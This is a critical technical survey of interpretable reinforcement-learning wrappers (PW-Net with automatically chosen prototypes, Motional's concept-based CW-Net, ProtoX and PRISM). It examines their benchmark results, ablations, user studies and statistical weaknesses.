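| Humanoid Standup | 75,112.60 ± 840.25 | 74,980.37 ± 816.84 | 74,930.50 ± 837.61 | – | – |

The new method has a higher average than PW-Net in every environment, but only the difference in Pong is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Vamshi and Yang give no significance tests, and they call the ± figures standard deviations in one place and standard errors in another. In BipedalWalker, the new method's results varied one-twentieth as much as PW-Net's. If that holds up, it would matter more than the higher average, because it could mean fewer falls.

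Humanoid Standup is the strongest case for automatic selection, because it is hardly possible to pick prototypes by hand there. The agent wrapped with automatically selected prototypes matches the original, but so does PW-Net, apparently using average states as prototypes, which require no search. The scores of the two wrapped agents differ by 132 points out of 75,000.

The similar scores in Car Racing may partly reflect a ceiling. On the standard scale, Jain's driver scores just above the 900 points at which the game counts as solved, according to *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025). If its score of about 220 on the wrapper papers' scale is also close to the maximum, better prototypes could not raise the return much.

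The two weak baselines are of little help in judging the new method. The k-means wrapper probably fails because it lacks trained projections, regardless of which prototypes it uses. VIPER's decision tree must split on individual numbers in the state, so it has no result for the two games played from pixels. It did badly even in Lunar Lander, where the state has only eight numbers. Vamshi and Yang don't report the tree's size or how it handles the walker's continuous controls, so it may have done badly because it was poorly set up.

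### Is the comparison with PW-Net fair?

Vamshi and Yang write that the methods share the same encoders, training procedure, settings and random seeds, and differ only in how they select prototypes. That can't be true of Pong and Car Racing, because the PW-Net figures for those two come from Kenny and colleagues. Part of the 4.24-point gap in Pong could therefore come from a different recording or different training settings.

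They reused the old figures, saying that human-picked prototypes can't be reproduced. This reason is odd for Car Racing, because they later showed those prototypes to user-study participants. They evidently had the pictures, so they could have searched the original recording for the matching states or asked for those states.

It also matters which of the two descriptions of PW-Net's prototypes is correct for tasks without images. For the humanoid, class averages give 17 prototypes, each mixing opposite movements, while recorded states close to an ideal action give up to 34 and keep opposite movements separate. The two baselines can therefore differ in what the head can compute, as well as in which states the user sees. A smaller inconsistency is that the list of pretrained agents names CartPole, another practice task, where the results have Acrobot.

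These problems don't affect the comparison with the original agents, which Vamshi and Yang ran themselves in every environment. This comparison supports their main practical claim that PW-Net works without hand-picked prototypes.

### The gain in Pong

In Pong, the wrapped agent's score is 2.89 points higher than that of the agent it imitates. If the ± figures are standard errors, this difference is almost five times the combined uncertainty of 0.60. If both agents always win, the wrapped agent concedes about three fewer points per game.

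The ± figure leaves out an important source of chance, though, which is the search for prototypes. The five training runs repeat only the second stage, with the same prototypes each time. If the search happened to find an unusually good set of six, all five runs would benefit, and the ± figure would stay small. To show that the method usually produces a gain, Vamshi and Yang would have to repeat the search several times, preferably on new recordings.

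Tuning is a less likely explanation. They measured the return in Pong under nine settings but kept a patch dimension of 3 and a threshold of 90%, as in Bhatnagar and Ahuja, even though a lower dimension and a higher threshold did better in their tests.

Other wrapped Pong agents, such as those of Borzillo and colleagues, also score about a point higher or lower than the original. Imitation training ignores reward, so the larger gain here is more likely to be a lucky side effect than the better generalisation that Vamshi and Yang suggest.

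The gain is useful for building a better Pong player, but less useful for understanding the original agent. A perfect copy would also have scored about 12. A score of 14.96 means the wrapped agent behaves differently in situations that decide points, so its prototypes explain some moves the original agent would not have made. Vamshi and Yang don't report action agreement for any environment, so it is unclear how often the two agents would choose different moves.

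### Ablations and computing cost

Vamshi and Yang varied the settings one at a time in BipedalWalker and Pong.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|
| Patch dimension m | 2 to 8 | Falls as m rises |
| Reconstruction threshold | 70% to 95% | Rises |
| Off-patch exponent Nα | 1 to 6 | Rises |
| In-patch exponent Nβ | 0.5 to 3 | Falls |
| Distance scale δ | 0.8 to 3.2 | Little change |
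| Sharpness κ | 5 to 32 | Mostly rises |
| Margin μ | 0.001 to 0.2 | Little change |
| Momentum γ | Not stated | Rises |
| Number of prototypes | Not stated | Walker: rises, then levels off; Pong: rises, then falls |

The results for the two exponents fit the geometric idea. As Nβ rises towards Nα, states in the same patch stop getting higher similarities. In the earlier example, raising Nβ from 0.5 to 3 lowers A's similarity from 0.82 to 0.30, below B's 0.41. Bhatnagar and Ahuja also found that image search was about 10% worse when the exponents were equal.

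Vamshi and Yang attribute the decline in Pong with many prototypes to noise from encoding pixels, but they didn't test this. The walker's states also pass through a neural encoder before the search begins.

The ablations change settings, but none removes the geometric loss or replaces the whole search with something simpler, which would be the most useful test. A designer could pick a random recorded state from each class, or the one closest to the class average, in a few seconds. If that gave the same returns, the first stage would be worthwhile only if it produced better explanations. The close match between PW-Net with average states and the new method in Humanoid Standup suggests that a simpler choice could indeed give the same returns.

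The search takes about seven hours on a single graphics card (an NVIDIA RTX A6000) and uses 640 MB of memory. Calculating the similarities in parallel cuts the time to about two hours but raises peak memory to around 4,700 MB. Most of the time is presumably spent repeatedly fitting patches and comparing pairs of states, since a batch of 128 states contains 8,128 pairs. These requirements are manageable for a research lab, but a person could probably choose four frames for Car Racing in less time.

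### The user study

To test whether the prototypes help people, Vamshi and Yang ran a study with two groups of 25 using Car Racing. Both groups saw the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the standard game, and the car handled all of them. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. One group saw the automatically chosen prototypes. The other group read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

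In the familiar scenes, the two groups gave similar ratings. In the unfamiliar ones, people who had seen the prototypes gave lower ratings that better matched what happened, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. The prototypes seem to have made people more cautious only where caution was warranted.

Vamshi and Yang report no significance tests for this difference. With 25 people per group, a study needs a difference of at least about 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten ratings from the same person aren't independent, because some people are consistently more trusting than others.

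Participants could also get all 20 scenes right just by judging whether each one looked strange, because the car failed in every unfamiliar scene and did well in every familiar one. Having pictures of ordinary driving at hand makes that judgment easier. A harder test would include unfamiliar roads that the car can handle and ordinary bends where it fails. To tell these apart, participants would have to understand the agent rather than just notice strange scenery.

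This shortcut is especially plausible because the prototypes served as a general explanation of the agent, and Vamshi and Yang don't mention showing similarity scores for individual scenes. If participants saw no scores, any benefit must have come from the pictures. The other group's text further complicates the comparison, because "millions of simulations" might make a car sound experienced and therefore safe. A third group shown random frames from the recording would have tested whether the choice of pictures matters.

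Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the automatic prototypes and the human-picked ones from PW-Net represented their actions. The ratings were about equal for acceleration, but slightly higher for the human-picked prototypes for braking, left turns and right turns. Vamshi and Yang call these differences marginal, again without a statistical test. If people had no real preference, the ratings for all three of those actions would still favour the human-picked prototypes about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that people choose better prototypes than the automatic method.

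Vamshi and Yang also claim the same benefit for complex tasks where people can't select prototypes by hand. They tested users only on Car Racing, where a person can choose good examples at a glance. No one has tested whether people can learn anything from the prototypes for Humanoid Standup.

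## CW-Net: concepts in place of prototypes on a real self-driving car

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) keeps the frozen encoder of the earlier wrappers, but instead of comparing a situation with examples, its new head scores how strongly named concepts apply, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". Kenny and Shah, two of PW-Net's three designers, built CW-Net with engineers at Motional, a robotaxi developer, and ran it on one of the company's cars. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) first described it in a preprint. *Nature* published the final article, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, on 2 September 2026.

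The wrapped planner drives almost as well as the original, and its concept display helped a safety driver notice a fault that the car's sensible behaviour had hidden. But the concept readings in the preprint are often wrong, so they are harder to use than the concepts' names suggest.

### The planner

CW-Net wraps a motion planner, the program that decides where a self-driving car should go over the next few seconds. This planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues tested in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

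DriveIRL receives a summary of the scene instead of camera images. Other software produces this summary from the sensor data. It contains the type, outline and speed of each nearby road user, along with a detailed map and the route. The planner works in three stages.

1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories. Each follows the route at a constant acceleration, somewhere between a hard brake (−5.0 m/s²) and a moderate increase in speed (1.5 m/s²).
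2. A safety filter removes the dangerous ones. It assumes that the car follows a trajectory for one second and then brakes firmly while the vehicle ahead brakes hard. If the gap would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the trajectory is out.
3. A neural network scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Only the third stage learns from data. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain expert behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. DriveIRL treats a trajectory's score as that reward and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Training adjusts the network to make the candidate closest to what a skilled human driver did more probable. The recordings cover about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, divided into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each.

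This planner splits into an encoder and a last layer much like the game-playing agents, except that the encoder runs once for every candidate. With s for the scene and τₖ for the kth candidate,

zₖ = f_enc(s, τₖ)

rₖ = W zₖ + b

### Concepts between the encoder and the score

CW-Net freezes everything before the last layer and discards the last layer itself. In its place come two trained parts, a concept classifier g and a new scoring layer h:

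cₖ = g(zₖ)

r′ₖ = h(cₖ)

Here cₖ is a short list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per concept. These numbers replace PW-Net's similarity scores as the only route from the encoder to the decision. Momchil Tomov, an engineer at Motional, stresses this point in the company's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026).

The concept readings have to differ between candidate trajectories. If every concept had the same value for all 100 trajectories, the scoring layer would receive identical inputs and give them all the same score. Each reading therefore describes the scene together with one plan for driving through it. For example, holding speed behind a braking van might get 0.9 for "approaching stopped vehicle", while stopping early in the same scene might get 0.6.

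The design comes from image classification, where *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced networks whose middle layer must predict named concepts before the rest of the network answers. Those networks learn the concepts from the start, but *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) showed how to convert a network that is already trained. CW-Net borrows from that method.

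Converting a finished network is harder than training with concepts from the start, because the encoder was never trained to represent the concepts separately. In one experiment in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for networks trained with concepts, but 0.72 when a linear classifier predicted the concepts from an ordinary network after training. CW-Net has the same difficulty, since g can only use what the frozen planner encodes.

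### Two losses and 130 million scenes

Training has two aims. The concept readings should match the labels, and the wrapped planner should choose the same trajectories as the original. Each aim has its own loss. For labels that are either 0 or 1, the standard choice is binary cross-entropy:

L_concept = −Σⱼ [yⱼ log cⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − cⱼ)]

where yⱼ is the label for concept j and cⱼ is the reading. If the car really is close to a cyclist, a reading of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a reading of 0.1 costs 2.30. The imitation loss plays the same role as in PW-Net. Since the planner picks from a list, a natural choice is the cross-entropy used for Pong, −log P(τ*), where τ* is the trajectory the original planner chose. The concept loss gives the readings their names, and the imitation loss keeps the car driving as before. Without the concept loss, g could output any numbers that helped with the ranking,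 and "close to cyclist" would be an arbitrary name for one of them.

PW-Net needed only a few chosen frames and no labels beyond the original agent's actions. CW-Net was trained on 130 million examples, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. That is too many to label by hand, so rules presumably assigned most of the labels. Phan-Minh and colleagues used rules of this kind to define scenario tags for DriveIRL. A scenario counts as "Close" if the distance to the vehicle ahead, divided by the car's own speed, is less than 1.7 seconds. It counts as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" if the car is moving towards a stopped vehicle and gets within 10 metres.

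Rules like these make labels easy to produce, but they impose sharp cutoffs on situations that vary gradually. At 10 m/s, a car 16.9 metres behind another is "Close", and one 17.1 metres behind is not. A classifier that outputs 0.5 in both cases correctly treats them as borderline, but it still gets one of the labels wrong.

Labels of this kind also describe what happened on the road, where the recorded car followed only one trajectory, so they don't specify how a reading should change between that trajectory and the 99 others. The imitation loss has more influence than the labels over the differences between candidates that decide where the car goes, because it compares those candidates.

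### Why names instead of pictures

A safety driver has seconds to react and can take in a name much faster than an example. With PW-Net, the driver would have to work out what the road and a stored scene have in common, whereas CW-Net gives the feature's name, such as "approaching stopped vehicle".

Anyone can also check whether a concept reading is correct. If the display shows a stopped vehicle when the road is empty, the driver knows at once that the reading is wrong, and a researcher can count such errors over thousands of recorded scenes. Prototypes have no comparable error rate, because nobody has a list of correct similarities to compare against.

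The main drawback is the need for concept labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call concept models restrictive for this reason and add that these models are often less accurate than unrestricted networks. For images, they reduce the need for labels by transferring concepts from other datasets or from text descriptions. A planner that works from outlines and speeds can't easily use concepts learned from photographs.

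The list of concepts is also fixed in advance. If the car slows for an ambulance and the list has no concept for emergency vehicles, the scoring layer can still produce the braking, but only through the concepts it has. The display might then show a raised reading for "approaching stopped vehicle". With prototypes, the user would see a whole scene and might spot a resemblance that nobody had named. The researchers plan to extend CW-Net to more concepts, which would reduce this problem but require more labels and make the display busier.

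### A classifier that drives and one that watches

In their preprint, Kenny and colleagues describe a second design in which the concept classifier runs alongside the planner. The original last layer still scores the trajectories. The classifier uses the same encoder output and sends its results to the display, but not to the car.

The driving doesn't depend on this parallel classifier, so adding it can't harm the driving, but its outputs also aren't part of how the car chose its trajectory. If the classifier outputs 0.9 for "close to cyclist", then z contains something that tends to accompany cyclists, but the last layer might give it a weight of zero.

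In the causal design, where the concepts feed the score, an engineer can test a concept's influence by setting its value, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", to zero for every candidate, recomputing the scores and checking whether the car still chooses to brake. *Concept Bottleneck Models* presents this kind of test as the main difference between a bottleneck and a classifier added on the side. Even if the added classifier predicts a concept well from some combination of neurons, nobody knows how to adjust the network's activations to change its representation of that concept alone.

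The causal design gives a true account of the calculation in the wrapped planner. But a concept reading can still be wrong about the road, and information beyond what the concept's name describes can leak through the concept layer.

### Good driving with inaccurate concepts

Tomov puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%. In the preprint, the concept classifier caught 77% of the situations it should have caught (its recall), but 23% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

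Much of this comes from rarity. In the DriveIRL data, "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" applies to 8.4% of scenarios. Suppose CW-Net's version of the concept were equally common and had the overall precision and recall. Of 1,000 scenes, 84 would contain a stopped vehicle ahead, and the classifier would detect 65 of them. It would also raise about 216 false alarms in the other 916 scenes, or roughly one in four. A rule that never raised an alarm would be right in 916 scenes, against about 765 for the classifier, but it would be useless. The classifier's alarms are informative because they raise the chance of a stopped vehicle from 8.4% to 23%, though most of them would still be false.

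These errors don't necessarily affect the driving, because the choice of trajectory depends on how the readings differ between candidates, while precision depends on how high the readings are. In an invented scene with an empty road, the scoring layer multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by −10 and "slow" by −1 and adds the results.

| Candidate | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Slow" | Score |
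|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.62 | 0.10 | −6.3 |
| Ease off | 0.58 | 0.30 | −6.1 |
| Stop | 0.55 | 0.90 | −6.4 |

The car eases off. If the original planner did the same, the imitation loss has little to correct. But every reading in the first column is above 0.5, so the display explains the slowdown by reporting a stopped vehicle that isn't there. Subtracting 0.2 from each of those readings would remove the false alarm without changing how the car drives, because every score would rise by 2.

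The cyclist concept did far worse than the others. In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.21 and a recall of 0.42 for it on held-out data (recordings not used in training). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was close to zero. If scenes with a nearby cyclist are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the scenes without one, and the classifier must have falsely reported a cyclist in about four out of five of them. That would make it more likely to report a cyclist when there was none than when there was one.

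This is because the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive cyclists as input, as The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes in its coverage of the *Nature* article. The frozen encoder had no direct information about cyclists, so the classifier had to guess from other features of the scene. The original planner ignored cyclists too, so a useless cyclist reading did not make the wrapped planner worse than the original.

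MIT News attributes accurate concept recognition to the size of the training set. The preprint's figures don't support that, and The Rundown notes that the validation results accompanying the *Nature* article also contain classification errors. Adding more scenes can't help the classifier recognize something that is missing from the encoder's input.

A driving difference of less than 1% could still matter because an average can hide a change in rare cases, as with the wrapped walker's possible falls. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed one input from DriveIRL's network, the maximum sideways acceleration, the overall safety score fell by less than 1%, from 0.925 to 0.917, but the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. That increase, from about one collision to five in 1,000 scenarios, could be due to chance, but a difference of that kind would barely show in an average.

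### Parked vehicles, a cone and a cyclist

On a private track, the researchers studied how a safety driver's understanding of the car changed with the concept display. Three notable events support different conclusions.

The first event, in the preprint, involved parked vehicles. The classifier ran in parallel here, so its readings had no effect on the driving. They could help a driver guess, perhaps correctly, what the planner had picked up from the scene. But the event can't show that the displayed concept caused the car's behaviour, because the car would have behaved the same way with the classifier switched off.

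In the second event, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle based on its past training data.

Removing the cone tested the driver's explanation and ruled it out. The display had pointed to a different explanation, which is what an engineer wants from it. The rest of the conclusion is less secure. In the causal design, a high reading enters the score, so the false vehicle probably contributed to the stop. But the classifier raises many false alarms in ordinary driving, and this one may have begun there and not in the original planner. Running the original planner past the same spot would help to settle that. Attributing the error to the training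 data would also require finding the scenes that taught the network to expect a vehicle there.

The third event is the most important for safety. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, which the driver took to mean that it had recognised the cyclist and planned to stop. But the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%, according to the preprint, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner didn't use that information. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system stopped the car.

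Lab2Car (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) is the software layer between the planner and the car that made it possible to run CW-Net on the road. It takes a rough trajectory from any experimental planner and turns it into limits on where the car may be at each moment, given the road edges and the predicted movements of other road users. An optimiser then finds a smooth trajectory within those limits.

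Lab2Car can make a dangerous planner look competent. In simulations with another learned planner, Urban Driver, front collisions fell from 0.063 to 0.008 per scenario once Lab2Car accounted for moving obstacles. On a private track, safety drivers had to prevent two collisions with that protection off and none with it on. A passenger would have seen the car stop safely behind other vehicles, but would have learned nothing about what the planner had proposed.

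The concept display was useful in the cyclist event because it described the planner separately from the car. The car braked in front of the cyclist because the backup system intervened, not because a concept triggered it. Tomov's claim in Motional's account of the explanations, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", therefore does not always hold. CW-Net explains the trajectory the planner proposed. When another system overrides that proposal, the display can only show that the usual reason for the car's action is missing.

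The low reading was also partly luck. The classifier falsely reports cyclists in four out of five ordinary scenes, so it could easily have shown a high value on that stretch of track. The driver would then have felt reassured about a planner that didn't take cyclists into account. A more reliable check is to drive past the same place with and without the cyclist and compare the readings. If they are the same, whether high or low, the planner probably isn't taking the cyclist into account.

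### What people could predict

One driver's change of mind on a test track can't show how much the display helps in general, so the researchers also ran larger studies. The preprint reports one with 120 participants. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* article includes two studies, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts and another with 99 people who had passed attention checks. Adding the three together could count people twice, because the 99 who remained after exclusions may overlap with the 120.

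Both *Nature* studies took place online and used real situations from the roads of Las Vegas. Participants predicted the vehicle's behavior better with CW-Net's explanations, an improvement MIT News calls significant. In the 99-person study, predictions also improved for surprising events, which matter most because a supervisor has little to do while the car behaves as expected.

Nine experts are too few for a useful comparison with the other 30 participants. With groups of those sizes, a difference in benefit would probably be detectable only if it were about one standard deviation or larger. Yet Motional's safety drivers and engineers are the people most likely to use the display soon. They could gain less from it than novices because they already know a lot about how planners fail, or more because they know what to do with a strange reading.

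The 99-person study has a better comparison group than most studies of wrappers. Some explanations were concept readings and others gave the car's speed and steering, so the comparison partly controls for the effect of extra information. If the 99 people formed two equal groups, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

However, speed and steering describe what the car is already doing, while "approaching stopped vehicle" describes what lies ahead. People might predict better simply because the display drew their attention to the right part of the road. To test this, a third group could see correct labels computed from the scene without the planner. If they predicted equally well, CW-Net would be helping people by describing the traffic rather than by giving them insight into the planner.

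That possibility is hard to dismiss because a person was driving when the car made the study's public-road recordings, so the concept readings didn't control the motion in those clips. If participants predicted that motion, the readings helped them predict a human driver, and the causal link between concepts and trajectory played no part. If they predicted what the planner would have done, the link did matter, but nobody saw the car carry out the plan. Either way, the study is good evidence that concept readings are informative, but much weaker evidence that people benefited from the explanations being causal.

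The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept. They note on their project page, as The Rundown reports, that they tested few scenarios and only one type of planner. That planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so its faults were easier to find than those of a finished product would be.

They also found that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and they warn that a display in a production car must not distract. Drivers have little time to interpret the concepts that matter most. Under DriveIRL's definition, "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" begins to apply at 10 metres. A car at 10 m/s covers that distance in one second, and needs the full 10 metres to stop even with the hardest braking in the planner's list.

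## ProtoX and PRISM: two other uses of representative states

PW-Net and CW-Net both keep the original agent's encoder and train a new head to copy the agent's actions. ProtoX and PRISM each do only one of these things. ProtoX copies the agent's actions without access to its encoder and matches them about 95% of the time, so close copying doesn't require the encoder. PRISM keeps the encoder but trains a new policy that may play quite differently. In one of its two games, the new policy does no better than random play, which shows that keeping the encoder doesn't always preserve the agent's skill.

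### Learning from recordings alone

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains a game-playing agent using only a recording of states and the action the agent chose in each. In the experiments, the recording contained 30,000 states. ProtoX does not use the agent's weights or interact with the game, so a company could have its agent explained without handing over the network.

Without the agent's encoder, ProtoX has to learn its own way of turning screens into vectors. It does this by contrastive learning, which pulls some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart, without human labels. Each training example consists of four recorded states: an anchor s, a state s⁺ close to it in time with the same action, a state s⁻ close in time with a different action, and a state s⁻⁻ from much earlier or later. With D for the squared distance between two encoded states, the loss is

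L = max(D(s, s⁺) − D(s, s⁻) + m₁, 0) + max(D(s, s⁺) − D(s⁻, s⁻⁻) + m₂, 0)

The first term reaches zero once s is closer to s⁺ than to s⁻ by the margin m₁. For example, with m₁ = 1 and squared distances of 0.5 to s⁺ and 0.8 to s⁻, the term is 0.7, and training pushes s⁻ away until its squared distance is 1.5. The second term does the same for s⁻ and s⁻⁻, which should be further apart than s and s⁺. An additional loss trains the encoder to keep enough information to redraw the screen. Ragodos and colleagues then freeze the encoder.

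### Visual and scenario similarity

This encoder mostly captures visual similarity. In the platform game *Super Mario Bros.*, the nearest neighbours of a state where Mario jumps over a hole are other states where he does the same. Explanations need this visual similarity because people may stop believing an explanation that describes two unrelated pictures as similar.

Mario jumps over both holes and pipes, which look nothing alike. Ragodos and colleagues use the term "scenario similarity" for cases like this, where the agent takes the same action for similar reasons though the screens look different. Two almost identical frames can also require different actions.

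To capture scenarios, ProtoX passes the encoded state through a linear layer A, which it trains together with the prototypes. A penalty on ‖AᵀA − I‖² stops this layer from undoing the visual similarity. If two encoded states differ by a vector v, their squared distance after the layer is

‖A v‖² = vᵀ AᵀA v

When AᵀA equals the identity matrix I, this equals ‖v‖², so distances don't change. The layer can bring pipes closer to holes only if AᵀA differs from I, and the weight on the penalty controls how large that difference can be. In the published example, pipes appear among the nearest neighbours of a hole after this layer.

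ProtoX can't check whether the reasons are similar, though, because the recording contains only actions. A jump over a pipe and a jump to hit a brick could end up close together just because the agent pressed the same button for both.

The rest of ProtoX resembles PW-Net. ProtoX learns several prototypes per action and turns the distance d to each into a similarity of exp(−0.05 d), which is 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.05 at 60. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the similarities to all prototypes, with positive or negative weights, and ProtoX predicts the action with the highest score. Every 25 epochs, ProtoX moves each prototype to the nearest recorded state. Many end up on the same state, so Ragodos and colleagues merge the duplicates, which reduced 350 prototypes to 17 in Mario's level 1-1.

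### How often ProtoX matches the agent

Ragodos and colleagues tested ProtoX on PPO agents in Pong, Seaquest and two Mario levels. The table gives the share of test states in which each method chose the same action as the agent. The figures in brackets cover only flip points, where the agent's action differs from its previous one.

| Method | Pong | Seaquest | Mario 1-1 | Mario 8-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
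| ProtoX | 95% (84%) | 96% (87%) | 93% (94%) | 95% (89%) |
| ResNet | 95% (80%) | 98% (99%) | 99% (97%) | 99% (99%) |
| VIPER | 45% (44%) | 31% (24%) | – | – |
| GAIfO | 19% (22%) | 11% (6%) | 33% (18%) | 25% (16%) |

The ResNet is an ordinary image network trained on the same recordings without prototypes, so comparing against it shows how much performance is lost by adding them. GAIfO is another uninterpretable imitation learner, but it also trains by playing the game. VIPER, the decision-tree method, was given hand-extracted features, such as the ball's coordinates, instead of pixels.

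Flip points are the harder test because an imitator that sees several past frames can learn to repeat the previous action, a failure that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes. If the agent changes its action once in twenty frames, such a copycat is right 95% of the time but wrong at every flip point. ProtoX clearly does more than repeat the previous action, but at flip points its error rate in Pong rises from 5% to 16%, and in Seaquest it falls 12 points behind the ResNet. The average loss of 3 points over all states therefore understates how much the prototypes reduce accuracy at flip points.

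Each figure comes from a single training run. Ragodos and colleagues did no user study. They also report no returns, since they aimed to predict the agent's actions rather than to play well. Borzillo and colleagues measured PW-Net's 89% agreement in Pong on a different agent, so that figure doesn't show that ProtoX copies agents more accurately. Agreement is still a standard test for explanations built from outside the agent. *ReShap* (2026) also scores its interpretable policies by the share of states in which they choose the original agent's action.

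### What an outside explanation can get wrong

An imitator can closely match the actions it was trained to copy, but for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator can learn to brake in response to the light. It will predict the driver's actions well, even on new recordings, although the light never made the driver brake.

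ProtoX's most striking demonstration has this weakness. Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumps and dies at the first enemy, then trained ProtoX on its recordings. They covered parts of the closest prototype and measured how much this changed its similarity to the current state. Only covering the sky seemed to make a difference, and they concluded that the agent looks only at the sky.

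But the map describes ProtoX's encoder, and the agent's own encoder might respond to the enemy, to the ground or to nothing on the screen. An agent that nearly always runs right is easy to imitate using almost any feature, so its actions hardly constrain which features ProtoX uses. Covering the sky in the agent's input and checking whether its action changes would show whether the agent uses the sky, but this test requires access to the agent.

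*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between answers and reasons in language models. It compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. The median r² between two models (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) was 0.72 for their answers, but 0.45 for how much those answers shifted when a sentence was deleted. The gap narrowed among questions with the same correct answer and reversed when both models were right, so its size depends on which cases one compares.

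PW-Net reuses the agent's encoder, so its head can't make the mistake of responding to information the encoder has discarded, whereas ProtoX can. This matters for finding faults because an outside model can hide them. CW-Net's planner, for example, received no direct information about cyclists, and an outside model trained on camera images could have recognised the cyclist and hidden that gap.

### PRISM's three stages

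Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, wanted agents trained by different algorithms to share what they had learned. PRISM works in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary agent and freeze its encoder. For Go on a 7 × 7 board, the encoder outputs 128 numbers.
2. Record these vectors during play and sort them into 64 groups with k-means.
3. Train a new policy whose only input is the number of the group with the nearest centre.

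The new policy amounts to a table with 64 rows, each a ranking of 50 moves (49 points on the board and a pass). It presumably skips illegal moves, since it would otherwise try to play on occupied points.

Pravetz calls the groups "concepts", but they have numbers instead of names. Nobody has tested whether people can tell what the positions in a group have in common. A designer could show the recorded position nearest to each centre, as the k-means version of PW-Net does.

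It is also unclear how closely the new policy copies the original agent. Pravetz reports win rates but not how often the two choose the same action, and describes the third stage as practice against an opponent in one place and as imitation in another.

### Go against a weak opponent

In Go, the new policy for a PPO agent won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent. A random player won 3.5%.

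These wins are weak evidence that the groups capture strategy. Pravetz trained another agent to imitate GnuGo, and its encoder put every position it met into the same group. Its new policy therefore ranked moves in the same order regardless of the board, yet it still won 98% of its games.

Pravetz then took 500 positions and manually replaced the assigned group with each of five others. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases, which he takes as proof that the groups drive behaviour. They do drive the new policy's behaviour, but only because its only other input is the legal moves. The figure measures how often two groups recommend different moves. It doesn't show that the original agent, which never used groups, relied on anything like them.

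A second test is more informative. Pravetz replaced the policy's moves in one group at a time with random legal ones. Doing this to group 16, which covers 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it to the most common group, with 33.0% of positions, cut it only to 90.6%. A user who judged a group's importance by how often it appears would be badly misled. (Pravetz also says that removing three of the groups improved the win rate, which is impossible from 100%.)

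Rerunning k-means from other random starting points produced quite different groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.214 (1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance). The index counts which pairs of positions share a group and ignores how the groups are numbered, so arbitrary numbering can't explain the low score, though Pravetz partly attributes it to that. Two positions that share a group in one run may well be apart in the next, so an explanation such as "this position belongs with that one" could depend on the random seed.

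### Moving groups between agents

To transfer a policy between two agents, Pravetz pairs each group from the first with one group from the second so that the paired groups' centres are as similar as possible overall. The second agent's encoder then assigns the board to a group, and the first agent's table supplies the move for the matching group, with no further training.

Two of the six transfers worked. A DQN agent won 76.4% of its games with the table of the agent that had imitated GnuGo, and 69.5% with the PPO agent's table. The other four transfers had win rates between 0% and 49.8%. The win rate was 9.2% when the groups were left unmatched, so that group 1 stayed group 1.

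Pravetz's results cast doubt on his conclusion that matched groups carry strategic knowledge. The best source was the agent whose encoder used a single group, so it had hardly any group-specific strategy to pass on. A faulty matching that sent everything to one group had a 97.2% win rate, far higher than the proper matching. Random matchings averaged 48.4%, ranging from 0% to 96%, and the difference from proper matching wasn't statistically significant.

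The centres are also unlikely to be comparable, because each encoder started from different random weights and, as the toy driver showed, training doesn't fix what any single number in z stands for. The similarities between matched centres were 0.02 to 0.05, close to the zero expected for unrelated directions. An opponent that a fixed ranking of moves can't beat would make a much better test.

### Where grouping fails

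Pravetz also tried PRISM on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The original PPO agent scored 15.1 points per life, while the new policy scored 0.3, the same as random play. With the DQN agent, the score fell from 9.8 to 0.5.

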